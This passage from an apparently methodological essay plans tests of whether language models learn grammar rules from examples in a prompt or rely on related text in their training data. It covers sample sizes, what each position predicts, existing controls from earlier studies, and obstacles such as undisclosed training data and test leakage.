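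The web-trained model also beats its twin by 20 points on the third-word rule, although neither has read about it. The gap could come from the exercises missing from the twin's training. Sceptics could call the benefit of those exercises exposure, while their opponents could call it a general skill of learning grammar. Training a third model with the exercises but without the languages would show how much of the 20 points came from practice.

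### How many questions

The number of questions needed for each score in a comparison of two scores is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true scores and *d* is the difference between them. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while limiting false alarms to 5%, counting errors in both directions. For scores of 45% and 55%, *n* is about 390.

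The effect of exposure is a difference between two differences, so it combines the uncertainty of four scores. Detecting an effect of 10 points takes about 780 questions for each score, about twice as many as detecting a 10-point difference between two scores. The four scores together require about 3,100 answers. Even then, an estimate of 10 points in the illustrative example would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

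These numbers are calculated as if every answer were independent, but a model that misunderstands a language will probably get many of its questions wrong. With 20 questions per language, even a correlation of 0.05 between answers about the same language nearly doubles the number of questions required. It is therefore better to generate many small languages than to ask hundreds of questions about one. For claims about rules, only questions on which the rule and its rivals predict different answers should count towards the total.

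### What each position predicts

The three positions make different predictions if their supporters commit to them before the test. The table gives a reasonable version of each.

| Comparison | Models abstract | Related text explains success | Patterns vary in generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-trained model: common and unattested rule | Little difference | Much worse on the unattested rule | Somewhat worse on the unattested rule |
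| Twin compared with web-trained model | Similar losses on both rules | Large loss on the common rule, so both scores are low | Larger loss on the common rule, but both scores stay above the rivals' |
| Held-out and familiar combinations | Little difference | Held-out score falls to the nearest-example program's | Score falls gradually as sentences become less like the examples |
| Rules added to examples | Both languages improve | Only the common rule improves | Both improve, the common rule more |
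| Mistakes on trap questions | Few, and unlike the rivals' | Mostly the same as the rivals' | Like the rivals' when a trap closely resembles an example |
| Different spelling, same number of tokens | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The last row checks whether the spellings are equivalent and can't be used to decide between the positions. A large change there would mean that the spellings were not equivalent, and the other results would have to be interpreted more cautiously.

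The view that models abstract would lose support if the web-trained model did no better than the rivals on held-out combinations, or if adding the rules made no difference. Failure on only the third-word rule would be weaker evidence against it, since the model might have abstracted the other rule.

If the twin followed both rules well on questions the rivals got wrong, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that related text explains success. With the illustrative scores, the twin's 50% on the third-word rule would be strong evidence against that claim if the rivals scored near zero. The 10 points due to exposure would still show that related text helps.

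The view that models use patterns of varying generality fits those scores best, but it also fits most mixed results after the fact. Its supporters would need to say before the test how they measure the distance between a test sentence and the examples. A score that stayed the same at every distance, or dropped suddenly to the rivals' level, would then count against the view.

### Existing controls and remaining obstacles

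Most of these controls already exist in separate studies.

| Control | A study that used it | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Rules without examples | Petty and colleagues | A model with known training text |
| Search of training text | Zimmerman and colleagues | A search by meaning, and a reserved set of test questions |
| Twin models | Levine and colleagues, with talkie | Equally clean text for both models |
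| Languages differing in one feature | Xu and colleagues | Learning from a prompt |
| Several scrambled spellings | Khouja and colleagues | An unattested rule |
| Rival learners | Hofmann and colleagues | An invented language |

Of the tests run in a prompt, the one by Zimmerman and colleagues comes closest to being complete. They searched eight bodies of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, which appeared in unrelated documents. They also compared each model's translations with random strings, but didn't run a nearest-example program or an exemplar model.

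Undisclosed training data is the hardest obstacle, because it limits the search and the twin comparison to weaker, open models. The strongest models can still take the rest of the test, but if they score lower on the unattested rule, it would be hard to tell how much of the drop is due to differences in exposure and how much to the rule's difficulty.

Twin models are also expensive to train. Two models trained on the same text can differ by chance, so the comparison needs several of each. A cheaper experiment would train two copies of one open model a little further, one on added descriptions of the question ending and the other on added neutral text. Spiesberger and colleagues did something similar with MuSR puzzles, in runs that took five to eight hours on a single processor. When the 10,000 training examples included four rewritten versions of each puzzle from one half of the test, scores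 on the other half were 10 to 11 points higher than after training on clean data. This method can measure the effect of extra exposure, but not what a model could do without the related text already in its training data.

Finally, other researchers need to see the questions to check the result, but published questions could end up in the next model's training data. The test's designers could publish the program that generates the languages and keep only the latest set private. A company could still train a model on thousands of languages from that program, so a later test would need new kinds of rules as well as new words.
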